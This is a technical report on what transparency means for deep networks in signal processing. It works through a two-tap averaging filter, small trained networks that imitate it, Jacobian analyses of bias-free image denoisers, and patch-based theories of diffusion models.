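# Explainable deep learning in signal processing: what transparency means

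## What signal engineers mean by a transparent system

Signal processing is the branch of engineering that deals with quantities that vary over time or space, such as sound, radio waves, heartbeats and images. Engineers commonly use it to remove noise, separate overlapping sources, detect events and recognise what a signal contains. For most of the field's history, they designed systems for these tasks by hand, starting from a mathematical model of the signal and the noise. Deep networks, which learn from examples, now do much of this work.

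In *Trusting in the Sciences Requires Explainability*, a July 2022 editorial for *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, Jutten wrote that the results of model-based methods can be explained directly, whereas explaining the results of many data-driven methods is tricky and takes additional experiments. Explainable deep learning is research into producing such explanations or building networks that need fewer of them. Its central concept, transparency, is the degree to which a person can know how a system turns its input into its output. Authors use the word in several senses, and a system can be transparent in one sense and opaque in another. The senses are easiest to tell apart in a system small enough to be transparent in nearly all of them.

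### Signals, spectra and filters

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a computer stores that voltage as a sampled signal, which is a list of voltage measurements taken at equal intervals. Telephone speech traditionally uses 8,000 samples a second. The symbol x[n] stands for sample number n, and x[n−1] for the sample before it.

Any finite stretch of samples equals a sum of sinusoids, the smooth waves of pure tones. Each sinusoid has a frequency, an amplitude (its size) and a phase (the point in its cycle at which it starts). A signal's spectrum shows how much of each frequency it contains. At 8,000 samples a second, the highest frequency the samples can represent is 4,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. At that frequency, the samples alternate between plus and minus. Engineers often state frequency relative to the sampling rate, as the angle Ω that a sinusoid moves through in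 its cycle from one sample to the next. A constant signal has Ω = 0 and the highest frequency has Ω = π. At 8,000 samples a second, Ω = π/2 therefore means 2,000 Hz.

The spectrum of a whole spoken sentence combines all its sounds. Speech engineers therefore cut the recording into short overlapping pieces, a few hundredths of a second long, and compute a spectrum for each. These spectra, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows energy. A vowel appears as a stack of bright bands, and an "s" appears as a bright patch towards the top. Many speech recognisers take this picture as their input instead of the raw samples.

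A digital filter is a formula that computes one signal from another. It is linear if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and if the output for a sum of two signals is the sum of the outputs for each alone. It is time-invariant if delaying the input merely delays the output. *The Simplest Lowpass Filter*, the first chapter of Julius Smith's textbook on audio filters, explains that when both conditions hold, a sinusoidal input always produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency. The filter can only scale the sinusoid and shift its phase. The frequency response, H, gives this scaling and shift for every frequency, and its magnitude |H| is the gain.

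### The two-tap average

The filter that will serve as the example throughout is about the smallest there is:

y[n] = 0.5x[n] + 0.5x[n−1]

Each output sample is the average of the current input sample and the previous one. A filter's "taps" are the input samples it combines, each multiplied by a weight. This filter has two taps.

To find the frequency response, feed in a pure tone, x[n] = cos(Ωn). The output is 0.5cos(Ωn) + 0.5cos(Ωn − Ω). The school identity cos A + cos B = 2cos((A−B)/2)cos((A+B)/2) turns this into

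y[n] = cos(Ω/2) · cos(Ω(n − ½))

This is the same tone, half a sample late, multiplied by a number that depends only on its frequency. So the gain is

|H(Ω)| = |cos(Ω/2)|

Textbooks usually derive this result with complex numbers. Serafin, in *Introduction to digital filters*, writes the response as H = ½(1 + e^(−jΩ)), which has the same magnitude. Smith (2007), in *Amplitude Response*, omits the factor of ½, so the gain is twice as large.

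At Ω = 0 the gain is 1, so a constant signal passes unchanged. At 8,000 samples a second, a 1,000 Hz tone keeps 92% of its amplitude, a 2,000 Hz tone keeps 71%, a 3,000 Hz tone keeps 38%, and a 4,000 Hz tone disappears. This happens because neighbouring samples in a slowly changing signal are nearly equal, so their average is close to either, while at the highest frequency they have opposite signs and cancel. A filter that keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones is called a low-pass filter. Narwaria (2022), in the lecture note *Explainable Machine Learning*, considers this filter at the same sampling rate and puts its cutoff at 2,000 Hz, where the gain has fallen to about 0.7.

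This is a mediocre low-pass filter. It still passes 38% at 3,000 Hz, which is too much for an engineer who wants to suppress everything above 2,000 Hz. But it is transparent, because the formula shows exactly how well it performs at each frequency.

The derivation also guarantees that the filter will add no new frequencies, even to signals nobody has tried. Any input is a sum of tones. Because the filter is linear, its output is the sum of its responses to those tones, and each response has the same frequency as its tone. Narwaria counts this guarantee among the things an engineer knows about the filter without running it.

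Nonlinear filters can create frequencies that were not in the input. For example, squaring every sample of a 1,000 Hz tone produces a constant plus a 2,000 Hz tone. When the input has several tones, a nonlinear filter generally creates new ones at all the sums and differences of their frequencies, according to *Linear Time-Invariant Digital Filters*, another chapter of Smith's textbook. The chapter also warns that without the rule for sums, there may be no better way to describe a filter than to list its output for each possible input.

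### Deep networks

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function and hands the results to the next layer. The small computing elements that do this are the units, and the numbers they compute are their activations. With two inner ("hidden") layers the whole computation reads

y = W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x))

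where x is the input, each W is a table of weights and f is the nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the ReLU, max(0, x), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

Without the function f, the three tables would multiply out into a single table, and the network would be one linear operation, however many layers it had. Adding f lets the network approximate far more complicated relations, but the network no longer follows the rule for sums. A ReLU, for example, removes the negative half-waves of a pure tone, which adds frequencies the tone did not have, so a network of such units generally has no frequency response.

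Engineers choose the number of layers, the number of units and the function f, and training sets the weights. The training program runs the network on examples with known desired outputs, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones with a loss function such as the mean squared error, and adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the difference. A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers then measure its performance on a held-out test set, which is not used in training. Here, "test accuracy" means any such measurement, including measures of error.

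The second running example is a large speech recogniser, a network that takes a spectrogram and outputs words. Suppose it has a hundred million weights. For comparison, Narwaria mentions a well-known 50-layer image-recognition network with more than 25 million.

### The whole, the parts and the training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divided transparency into three kinds according to what a person understands: the entire model (simulatability), its individual components (decomposability), or the algorithm that trained it (algorithmic transparency). These terms remain in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them.

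A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition limit disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. The two-tap average needs only two multiplications and an addition. A person reading out the recogniser's weights at one per second, day and night, would need more than three years before doing any arithmetic, so the recogniser is not simulatable under any interpretation of "reasonable".

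Signal engineers must mean more by transparency than simulatability, though. A filter that imitates a large room's one-second echo at 48,000 samples a second has 48,000 taps, so every output sample takes 48,000 multiplications. Nobody will do that by hand. Yet the filter is still linear and time-invariant, and a single plot of its frequency response describes what it does to any signal. Lipton denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a sufficiently high-dimensional one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. That seems too pessimistic for linear filters, because the frequency response is a short description of a long computation. The recogniser has no such description, and its size would matter much less if it had one.

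Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The two-tap average meets this requirement easily because its inputs are two neighbouring pressure readings and its weights are their shares in the average. Even here, a weight means little by itself. Serafin compares this filter with y[n] = 0.5x[n] − 0.5x[n−1], which has the same first weight but does the opposite, removing constant signals and passing the highest frequency unchanged. Lipton has a similar worry about linear models in statistics. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

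Each number at the recogniser's input measures the energy near some frequency at some moment, but the weights deeper in the network have no such plain meaning. Lipton counts the meaningful inputs in favour of deep networks, because these networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform comparably.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. An engineer could train the two-tap average by recording its inputs and outputs and choosing the two weights that minimise the squared error. If the recorded input is varied enough, the error plotted against the two weights forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so training ends at 0.5 and 0.5 wherever it starts. Lipton wrote that the training methods for deep networks were demonstrably powerful, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would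 work on a new problem.

Later authors have defined this third term, algorithmic transparency, differently. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2021) define it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* similarly describes a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that definition would include any network with published weights. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses of transparency as a hierarchy, in which a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton instead describes a trade-off in which linear models offer algorithmic transparency and deep networks on raw inputs keep more decomposability. This report uses Lipton's meaning of the term from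 here on.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

A program can be opaque even if it uses no machine learning. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), starts with scientific computing, where a climate model may have accumulated patches over the years that nobody can justify from theory. She distinguishes functional transparency (knowing the algorithm a program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out), and run transparency (knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data).

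Someone who knows that the two-tap filter averages each sample with the one before has functional transparency, but can still get the code wrong. Smith's example program processes long recordings in blocks, so it must carry the last sample of each block over to the next. If the input is the numbers 1 to 10 in two blocks of five, the second block of output should begin with the average of 5 and 6, which is 5.5. If the programmer forgets to carry the 5 over and the program uses zero instead, the block begins with 3. In a real recording, such jumps can cause audible clicks at the block boundaries. The plot of |cos(Ω/2)| does not show them, because it describes the algorithm and the mistake is in the code.

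A run can go wrong even when the code is correct. Suppose someone feeds the filter a recording made at 16,000 samples a second when the rest of the equipment assumes 8,000. The gain now falls to 0.71 at 4,000 Hz instead of 2,000. Creel's own example involves balloon-borne telescopes that measure faint microwave radiation from the early universe. At high altitude, cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal the flips, and the remedy is hardware that detects and repairs them.

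The recogniser's engineers wrote the code and can read all of it, and they can in principle trace every activation from a given input through to the output. In Creel's analysis of deep networks, the engineers still lack functional transparency, because they know the algorithm that trained the network but not how the "algorithm" it learned brings about its results. Tracing the activations does not show how much each unit contributed, or why a second network trained on the same task behaves differently. Run transparency would also require knowing who spoke in the recordings, into what microphone and in what room.

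Creel argues that having one of the three guarantees neither of the others. This counts against a hope she finds in the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that we can understand a whole computation by breaking it down into acceptable steps. A deep network is easy to break down this way, but doing so does not give us an understanding of the whole network.

### Physical meaning, and who has to see it

Adali, Guido and colleagues also give a shorter definition in *Interpretability, Reproducibility, and Replicability*, their guest editors' introduction to the magazine's 2022 special issue. They define interpretability as "the ability to attach a physical meaning to a solution". They place it within explainability, alongside reproducibility (the same data and code give consistent results) and replicability (new data or other methods give consistent answers to the same question). They say most traditional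 methods are comprehensible by construction because they begin from assumptions about the signal.

The two-tap average meets this definition. A technician can check its gain at 3,000 Hz with a tone generator and a meter, and its delay of half a sample is 62.5 microseconds at 8,000 samples a second. The recogniser's input, sound energy, and its output, words, have physical or at least familiar meaning, but the long stretch of processing between them does not. Narwaria locates the black box in that stretch, in the missing connection between the trained weights and their effect on the signal. He argues that size is not the whole cause, citing networks with only six weights that he trained to imitate the two-tap average.

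The editors' definition is useful, but it does not specify how much of a system must have physical meaning. A network with one layer of recognisable filters followed by fifty unexplained layers could be said to meet it, and so could a network whose physical interpretation is appealing but wrong.

It also doesn't settle who has to understand the meaning. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that transparency can refer either to properties of AI systems or to what people can know about them. In the second sense, transparency varies from person to person, and the two-tap average is opaque to anyone who doesn't know what a sinusoid is. Creel deals with this by restricting her analysis to skilled and knowledgeable people, setting aside opacity that comes from trade secrets or lack of training. Engineers who call a filter transparent make the same restriction,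 usually without saying so.

Laws and standards on transparency are written for other readers. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits. Whether a speech recogniser falls under the Article depends on its use, and a provider could meet much of the duty with a careful manual and good test results. The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed it. The bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 13, will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI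 Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, likewise grades the information that different groups should receive, from users to accident investigators. Both documents call for information that suits its readers rather than a general account of what each layer of a network computes.

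### One output or the whole system

An engineer may want to know why a speech recogniser wrote "ship" when a particular speaker said "chip". Explaining that one output may reveal very little about how the system tells the two words apart in general.

Creel objects to simulatability because tracing a single path through a program, such as one that stops at once with an error message, does not make the whole program more transparent. She argues that even tracing every path would not quite be enough, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. To predict the program's behaviour, and above all to find the source of unexpected behaviour, a person needs to know how its parts relate.

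For linear time-invariant filters the difference almost disappears, which may be why signal engineers did not have to worry about it for so long. If the input to the two-tap average is a single click, a 1 followed by zeros, the output is 0.5, 0.5 and then zeros. Every signal is a sum of scaled and delayed clicks, so this one output determines the output for every other input. In a network of ReLUs, no single output determines all the others. Lipton warns in particular about saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that would most influence the output if they changed. Each map applies to only one input, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

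Methods also differ in whether they make a network understandable after training or by design. A post hoc explanation describes the outputs or workings of a trained network without changing it. Belle and Papantonis list the usual kinds, including texts, visualisations, representative examples, simpler models that approximate the original, and scores for the importance of each input. Built-in interpretability comes from structure that engineers choose before training so that some parts of the network have a known meaning. For example, if training can adjust only the cutoff frequencies of the filters in the first layer, an engineer knows that every value learned there is a cutoff frequency.

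Lipton notes that explaining a model after training has the advantage of not reducing its predictive performance, but the explanation may be plausible and false. He describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on explanations from human players, puts the strategy into words. Those words may sound right without describing how the first model decides. Such an explanation would lack faithfulness, meaning agreement with what the network computes. Built-in structure also has a weakness, since it explains only the parts of the network that have it. Lipton does not treat the boundary between the two approaches as absolute, because some analysis after training tries to recover the meaning of individual parameters.

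### Four abilities

"Interpretable" has so many senses that calling a network interpretable conveys little. Lipton asks authors to define the term and, when they explain a network after training, to state an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. Four things that an engineer may want to do with a system can serve as objectives. Engineers can then judge a method for inspecting or building networks by how many of the four it makes possible and how reliably. The list draws mainly on Narwaria's comparison of designed and trained filters and on Creel's reasons for wanting transparency, but neither author gives it in this form.

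A transparent system lets an engineer predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, an engineer can use the gain formula |cos(Ω/2)| to calculate that a 3,500 Hz tone will keep about a fifth of its amplitude, without feeding one in.

An engineer can also identify what each part of a transparent system does. In the two-tap average, the delayed sample produces the smoothing. Without it, the filter has a gain of 0.5 at every frequency. Creel finds a demanding version of this idea in Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's work on climate models. For them, understanding a simulation means being able to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the simulation's successes and failures.

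An engineer may also want to change a system's behaviour by changing a part of it. Suppose the unwanted sound begins at 1,250 Hz instead of 2,000 Hz. Narwaria's solution is to average three samples instead of two. The same kind of calculation as before gives a gain of |1 + 2cos Ω|/3, which is 0.7 at 1,250 Hz. The change requires no new data and no training.

The remaining ability is finding faults before use. One fault in the new formula is that its gain, after falling to zero at about 2,670 Hz, rises again to one third at 4,000 Hz. The three-sample average therefore lets through some of the highest frequency, which the two-sample average removed completely. Engineers call this rise a sidelobe. Narwaria points out that an engineer can see it in the frequency response and take steps against it. With a trained network, the engineer may only be able to compare outputs with desired outputs and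 hope that the test set contains the frequencies that matter.

The two-tap average offers all four at once, but an example from image recognition suggests that a system can offer some without the others. Researchers at Google altered images step by step until a trained network responded strongly to them as pictures of a given object. The images for "dumbbell" came out with arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel judges that they would probably not have discovered this fault from the pattern of successful identifications alone. But they could not tell from the images which units to alter. She writes that the usual repair in such cases is to retrain the network, perhaps on a collection that includes dumbbells nobody is holding.

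## Reading a trained network as a filter

The most literal way to inspect a trained network is to write out the formula that its weights define and simplify it. Narwaria argues that this doesn't help an engineer even when the network is tiny. His lecture note is good for testing this claim because he trained his networks to imitate the two-tap average and printed all their weights.

### Four imitations of the two-tap average

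Each of these networks takes two neighbouring samples, x₁ and x₂, and should output their average. Narwaria trained them on 1,000 such pairs until the mean squared error was about 0.0001. Three of the networks have a single hidden layer of two units, so they have six weights each. One uses the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Another uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The third uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant, usually a small one. The fourth network also uses the leaky ReLU but has three hidden layers and 17 weights. On 200 new pairs, all four again had an error of about 0.0001.

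The formula for the ReLU network is

y = max{0, 0.8283·max(0, 0.6994x₁ + 0.7760x₂) − 0.1796·max(0, 0.4329x₁ + 0.8067x₂)}

Narwaria writes that it may be difficult to tell from this formula that the network is a low-pass filter. He attributes this to the lack of a link between weights and function, which he finds even in a network with six weights.

He then describes two problems the missing link causes. Adding a third sample was enough to lower the designed filter's cutoff to 1,250 Hz, but an engineer may have no general procedure for changing the network's weights to do the same. To fit a network onto a small device, an engineer has to drop some weights or store them with fewer bits, and without the link can only find out which ones matter by trial and error.

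Narwaria also worries that a great many networks fit the average equally well. If their explanations differ, it is unclear which one an engineer should believe about the underlying system, and why. If their explanations should all be the same, someone has to show that networks with different layers and nonlinear functions are equivalent. He finds neither answer comfortable and concludes that explainability has to be built in at the design stage.

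### Multiplying out the weights

The formula is easier to read than this suggests. (The arithmetic in this subsection and the next is the present author's own, done from the printed weights.) Suppose both samples are positive. Then both inner sums are positive, and so is the final result, so every max(0, ·) passes its contents unchanged and can be crossed out. What remains takes four multiplications and two subtractions:

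y = 0.5016x₁ + 0.4979x₂

This is the two-tap average with small errors in its weights. Computing its frequency response as before shows that it passes 99.9% of a constant signal and 0.4% of a 4,000 Hz tone, provided the tone has a positive offset large enough to keep the samples above zero.

The same multiplication works for the two leaky-ReLU networks:

| Filter, for positive samples | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Gain at 0 Hz | Gain at 4,000 Hz |
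|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU network | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Leaky ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.533 | 0.472 | 1.005 | 0.061 |
| Leaky ReLU, three hidden layers | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.992 | 0.040 |

So three networks with quite different weights have the same explanation on positive inputs, apart from differences that an engineer can measure. Those differences may matter, because the one-layer leaky network passes about 17 times as much of the highest frequency as the ReLU network does, although Narwaria reports about the same test error for both.

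The sigmoid network is harder to read as a filter because it isn't exactly linear over any range of inputs. The best an engineer can do is compute its slopes at one point. Around x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, both slopes are about 0.60, so a small, slow ripple around that level comes out 20% too large. Around 0.95, the same ripple comes out at about a third of its original size.

Multiplying out the weights also makes the effects of pruning easier to predict. Deleting the second hidden unit of the ReLU network leaves 0.579x₁ + 0.643x₂, which makes constant signals 22% too large. Lowering the remaining output weight from 0.8283 to 0.678 corrects this. With half the weights, the pruned network then passes 5% of the highest frequency, which is no worse than the one-layer leaky network.

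The redesign example is a bit unfair as a comparison, because the network has only two inputs and cannot take a third sample. Any two-tap filter that passes constant signals unchanged keeps at least 88% of a 1,250 Hz tone, so an engineer could not have moved the cutoff there by adjusting the weights of a designed two-tap filter either. An engineer who has read off the network's filter could add a third input and make the combined weights one third each. But the engineer would then be designing a filter by hand, with no contribution from the training, which is close to Narwaria's point.

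### A sine wave through the ReLU network

The analysis so far assumed positive samples. If both samples are negative, both inner sums are negative and the network returns 0, although the average of the samples is negative. The outermost max(0, ·) prevents the network from returning a negative number for any input. The network therefore computes, roughly, the two-tap average followed by a rectifier that sets negative values to zero.

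When the input is a slow sine wave of amplitude A, centred on zero as sound signals usually are, neighbouring samples are nearly equal, so the output is very nearly the sine with its negative half-waves removed. The Fourier series for that shape contains the original tone at half its amplitude, a constant of A/π (about 0.32A), a second harmonic of 2A/(3π) (about 0.21A), and weaker harmonics above it. A 100 Hz hum therefore comes out with a constant offset and a new tone at 200 Hz, neither of which a linear time-invariant filter can create.

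The network's error of 0.0001 on the test pairs suggests that few of them required a negative output, which it cannot produce. Narwaria doesn't give the range of his inputs, but if the samples had been spread evenly between −1 and 1, any network that never outputs a negative number would have had a mean squared error of at least 0.083, more than 800 times what he reports. Very quiet signals would also have hidden the fault, since small signals produce small errors, but the sigmoid network's output rules that out. It returns 0.053 for two samples of exactly zero, and the square of that is already some 28 times the reported error.

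Most likely, his training and test pairs contained few or no negative samples. Samples spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give the two leaky networks errors of 0.00016 and 0.00008, close to the reported figure. But on that range the ReLU network's error would be below 0.000001 and the sigmoid network's would be several times the reported value, so the exact range remains a guess.

The fault is easy to repair once it is known. An engineer can add a constant to the signal so that it stays positive and subtract the constant afterwards, or delete the three max operations. Reading the formula reveals both the fault and these repairs, so for this network the link between weights and function takes only a few minutes to find. Whether anyone can find it in a large network is a separate question, and there size does matter.

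### One linear formula for each region

Noting which units are active and then multiplying out the weights works for a ReLU network of any size. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write the result in the form

f(x) = A(x)·x + b(x)

Here x is the whole input, such as a list of samples or pixels. A(x) is a table of weights with one row for each output, and b(x) is a list of constants. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it is inactive. With that pattern of ones and zeros fixed, the network is a chain of weighted sums and added constants, which collapses into a single weighted sum plus a constant for each output. A(x) is also the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value.

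All inputs that produce the same pattern of active units form a region. Inside a region, the network is exactly a linear filter plus a constant. At the boundary, a unit switches on or off and the filter changes. The regions of Narwaria's ReLU network are wedges in the plane of x₁ and x₂ that meet at zero. One wedge contains all the positive pairs and has the weights 0.5016 and 0.4979. In another wedge, both weights are zero.

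In a linear time-invariant filter, A is the same for every input, and each of its rows is the row above shifted by one sample. A single frequency response therefore describes the whole filter. A ReLU network generally has neither property, so each row of A(x) describes only how the network computed one output sample or pixel from one input.

### Denoisers without additive constants

Denoising photographs suits this kind of analysis well because each output pixel is an estimate of the clean pixel in the same place, and engineers have decades of experience with denoising filters. Mohan and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random error at every pixel, to photographs. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation σ, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, to recover the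 originals.

They first measured the constant part b(x). It was small for noise levels within the training range, so the linear part did nearly all the denoising. For networks trained only up to σ = 30 or σ = 55, b(x) grew sharply as soon as the noise exceeded that range. Performance collapsed at the same point, and the networks removed much less noise than the images contained.

The next step was to take out every additive constant and train again. A network without constants has an exact property that is easy to prove. Multiplying a list of numbers by a positive factor changes none of their signs, so every ReLU stays on or off as before, and the factor passes straight through to the output:

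f(αx) = α·f(x) for any α ≥ 0

If the noisy image becomes twice as bright, the denoised image becomes exactly twice as bright. Ordinary networks do not have this property, because their additive constants stay the same when the input is scaled.

Mohan and colleagues removed the constants from four architectures and compared each network with its original version. Both versions performed about equally well at noise levels within the training range. Beyond that range, the original networks failed, while those without constants kept working. In one example, a network without constants that had been trained only on noise up to σ = 10 still denoised an image with σ = 90. Because each pair differed only in the constants, this is good evidence that the constants cause the failure. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why the networks without constants generalise so well. In preliminary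 tests on images that were both blurred and noisy, these networks generalised to new noise levels at a fixed blur, but not to new amounts of blur.

Narwaria's ReLU network has no constants either, so it follows the same scaling rule. If both samples double, its output doubles. It still cuts off negative half-waves, because the rule covers only factors that are zero or positive. A network without constants can break the linearity rules for sums and sign changes, so Mohan and colleagues overstate when they call it "strictly linear". This is easy to miss with photographs because clean pixel values are never negative, but engineers who apply the method to sound should check for it.

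Without b(x), output pixel i is the dot product of the i-th row of A(x) and the input. Mohan and colleagues plotted such rows as images. The weights in a row add up to one, so each row is a local average, although some weights are negative. In smooth parts of a photograph, the average covers a broad patch. Near an edge, the patch runs along the edge and excludes pixels on the far side. The patches are larger when the input is noisier.

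The classical Wiener filter also averages over larger areas when there is more noise, but it blurs edges because it averages the same way everywhere. Later hand-designed filters adapt to local structure, and the trained networks learned a similar strategy from examples.

The same matrix, A(x), can also be read through its singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of simple operations. Each operation measures how much of one pattern the input contains, multiplies that amount by a number (the singular value), and adds the scaled amount of a second pattern to the output. In the networks that Mohan and colleagues examined, most singular values were close to zero, so the networks discarded most patterns. For the rest, the input and output patterns were nearly the same and looked like features of the photograph. The networks were approximately keeping the part of the image made up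 of these few patterns and deleting everything else, much as older wavelet-based methods do.

This leads to a prediction about the error. Let d be the sum of the squared singular values, which is roughly the number of patterns kept. For images of 40 by 40 pixels, d could in principle be as large as 1,600. Mohan and colleagues found that it was much smaller and fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. If the kept patterns contain nearly all of the clean image, as they did in these tests, then the remaining error is mostly noise that got through:

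mean squared error ≈ σ²·d ≈ σ²·(constant/σ) = constant·σ

So doubling σ should double the squared error, whereas a filter that kept a fixed set of patterns would quadruple it. The measured performance agreed with the slower growth.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) describes a colour-image denoiser with 0.82 million parameters and no additive constants. Markou trained it up to about σ = 64 and tested it up to σ = 200, where it degraded smoothly and still removed much of the noise. He also found by measurement that a single layer of a common type, which rescales each input by its own spread, was enough to break the scaling rule. He did not train a matching network with constants, so the smooth degradation alone doesn't show what caused it. His program also clips noisy pixels to the permitted range before they reach the network. Clipping does not obey the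 scaling rule, so the rule holds for the network but not for the whole program.

The idea that the network keeps some patterns and deletes the others is the doubtful part. It holds only if the Jacobian is nearly symmetric, meaning that input pixel j affects output pixel i about as much as input pixel i affects output pixel j. Markou computed the size of J − Jᵀ relative to J, which is 0 for a symmetric matrix and at most 2, and got 0.93 for his network. This result is not directly comparable with that of the earlier study, which compared only the patterns with sizeable singular values and used other architectures and images. Still, his network is one example that does not fit the description, even though it denoises nearly as well as much larger networks. An engineer would need to measure the symmetry before relying on the description.

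### Separately trained denoisers

Narwaria asked whose explanation an engineer should trust when many networks fit equally well. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence for denoisers. The researchers split a collection of face photographs into two non-overlapping sets and trained one network on each. With up to 100 images per set, each network memorised its own images. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks learned nearly the same function and generated almost identical new faces from the same random noise.

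The two networks agree case by case, which is a stronger result than having the same average error. The study compared what the networks compute, not their weights, and both had the same architecture. Within those limits, it answers the worry about trust because, given enough data, an explanation of one network's function also holds for the other. Narwaria's two leaky networks also reached much the same filter with different weights, though on a far simpler task.

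Kadkhodaie and colleagues then found that the patterns these denoisers keep are ripples that run along the contours of the particular image and across its smooth areas. The denoisers multiply finer ripples by smaller factors. The researchers call such a set of ripples a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, "harmonic" because the ripples resemble sinusoids and "geometry-adaptive" because they follow the shapes in the image. The factors are a kind of frequency response, since a conventional filter also multiplies each sinusoid by its own factor, but the network's ripples change with each image.

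To find out whether the ripples come from the photographs or from the network, the team trained networks on artificial images for which mathematicians know the best possible denoiser. On images made of smooth areas with smooth contours, where such ripples are close to the best choice, the networks performed close to the optimum. A more telling test used pictures of a single disk, each described by five numbers: two for position, one for size and two for the brightness of disk and background. When noise is weak, the best denoiser keeps only the five patterns that correspond to changes in those numbers. The trained network kept those five but also kept ripples around the edge of the disk and across the background, which let noise through.

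This fault would have shown up in the test error only as a somewhat high number. The Jacobian shows which patterns carry the leftover noise. It also suggests that the architecture tends to produce ripples, which helps on photographs but hurts on disks. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels no longer belonged together, the network did much worse than on ordinary faces.

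### Predicting outputs from the training images

The Jacobian describes the network at a single input. Researchers have also looked for a formula that covers all inputs. This work began with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and repeatedly applying a denoiser that removes a little noise each time.

Diffusion models generate new images, although a perfectly trained one would only reproduce its training set. For a finite set of training images, the denoiser with the lowest possible error is a weighted average of the whole images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. When this denoiser is applied repeatedly, its output converges to a single training image.

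Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from two restrictions that convolution imposes. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of input around it (locality), and the same rule applies at every position (equivariance). They derived the denoiser with the lowest error among all those that obey both restrictions. Leaving out the scaling factors that diffusion models use, it is

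output at pixel n = Σ w(p) · (centre pixel of p)

w(p) ∝ exp(−‖input patch around n − p‖² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over every patch p in every training image, and the weights add up to one. The formula compares the surroundings of a pixel with all training patches and averages the centres of those that match. Different parts of a picture can match patches from different training images, so the formula generates mosaics that are new as whole pictures. The simplest case is a training set with one black and one white image. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can generate any of the very many black-and-white pictures in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch.

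Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. They tested two convolutional architectures on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the data and the architecture. For one combination, faces with the U-Net architecture, a variant of the formula without equivariance fitted better, apparently because that network could use each pixel's position in the picture.

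The formula also explains a familiar defect in networks trained on images of clothes, which sometimes generated trousers with three legs. Given the same noise, the formula generated them too. In the late stages, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, too small to contain both legs, so the calculation does not include the number of legs. Knowing this, an engineer can see what to change, whereas a test score could reveal only that such pictures occur.

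The prediction involves some fitting. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size in the trained networks from how far the Jacobian reaches from the central pixel, and adjusted their formula to match at each stage. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which puts several such formulas into one framework, says the patch sizes for the version without equivariance came from a manual search. Still, one patch size per stage is very little to adjust when predicting whole images.

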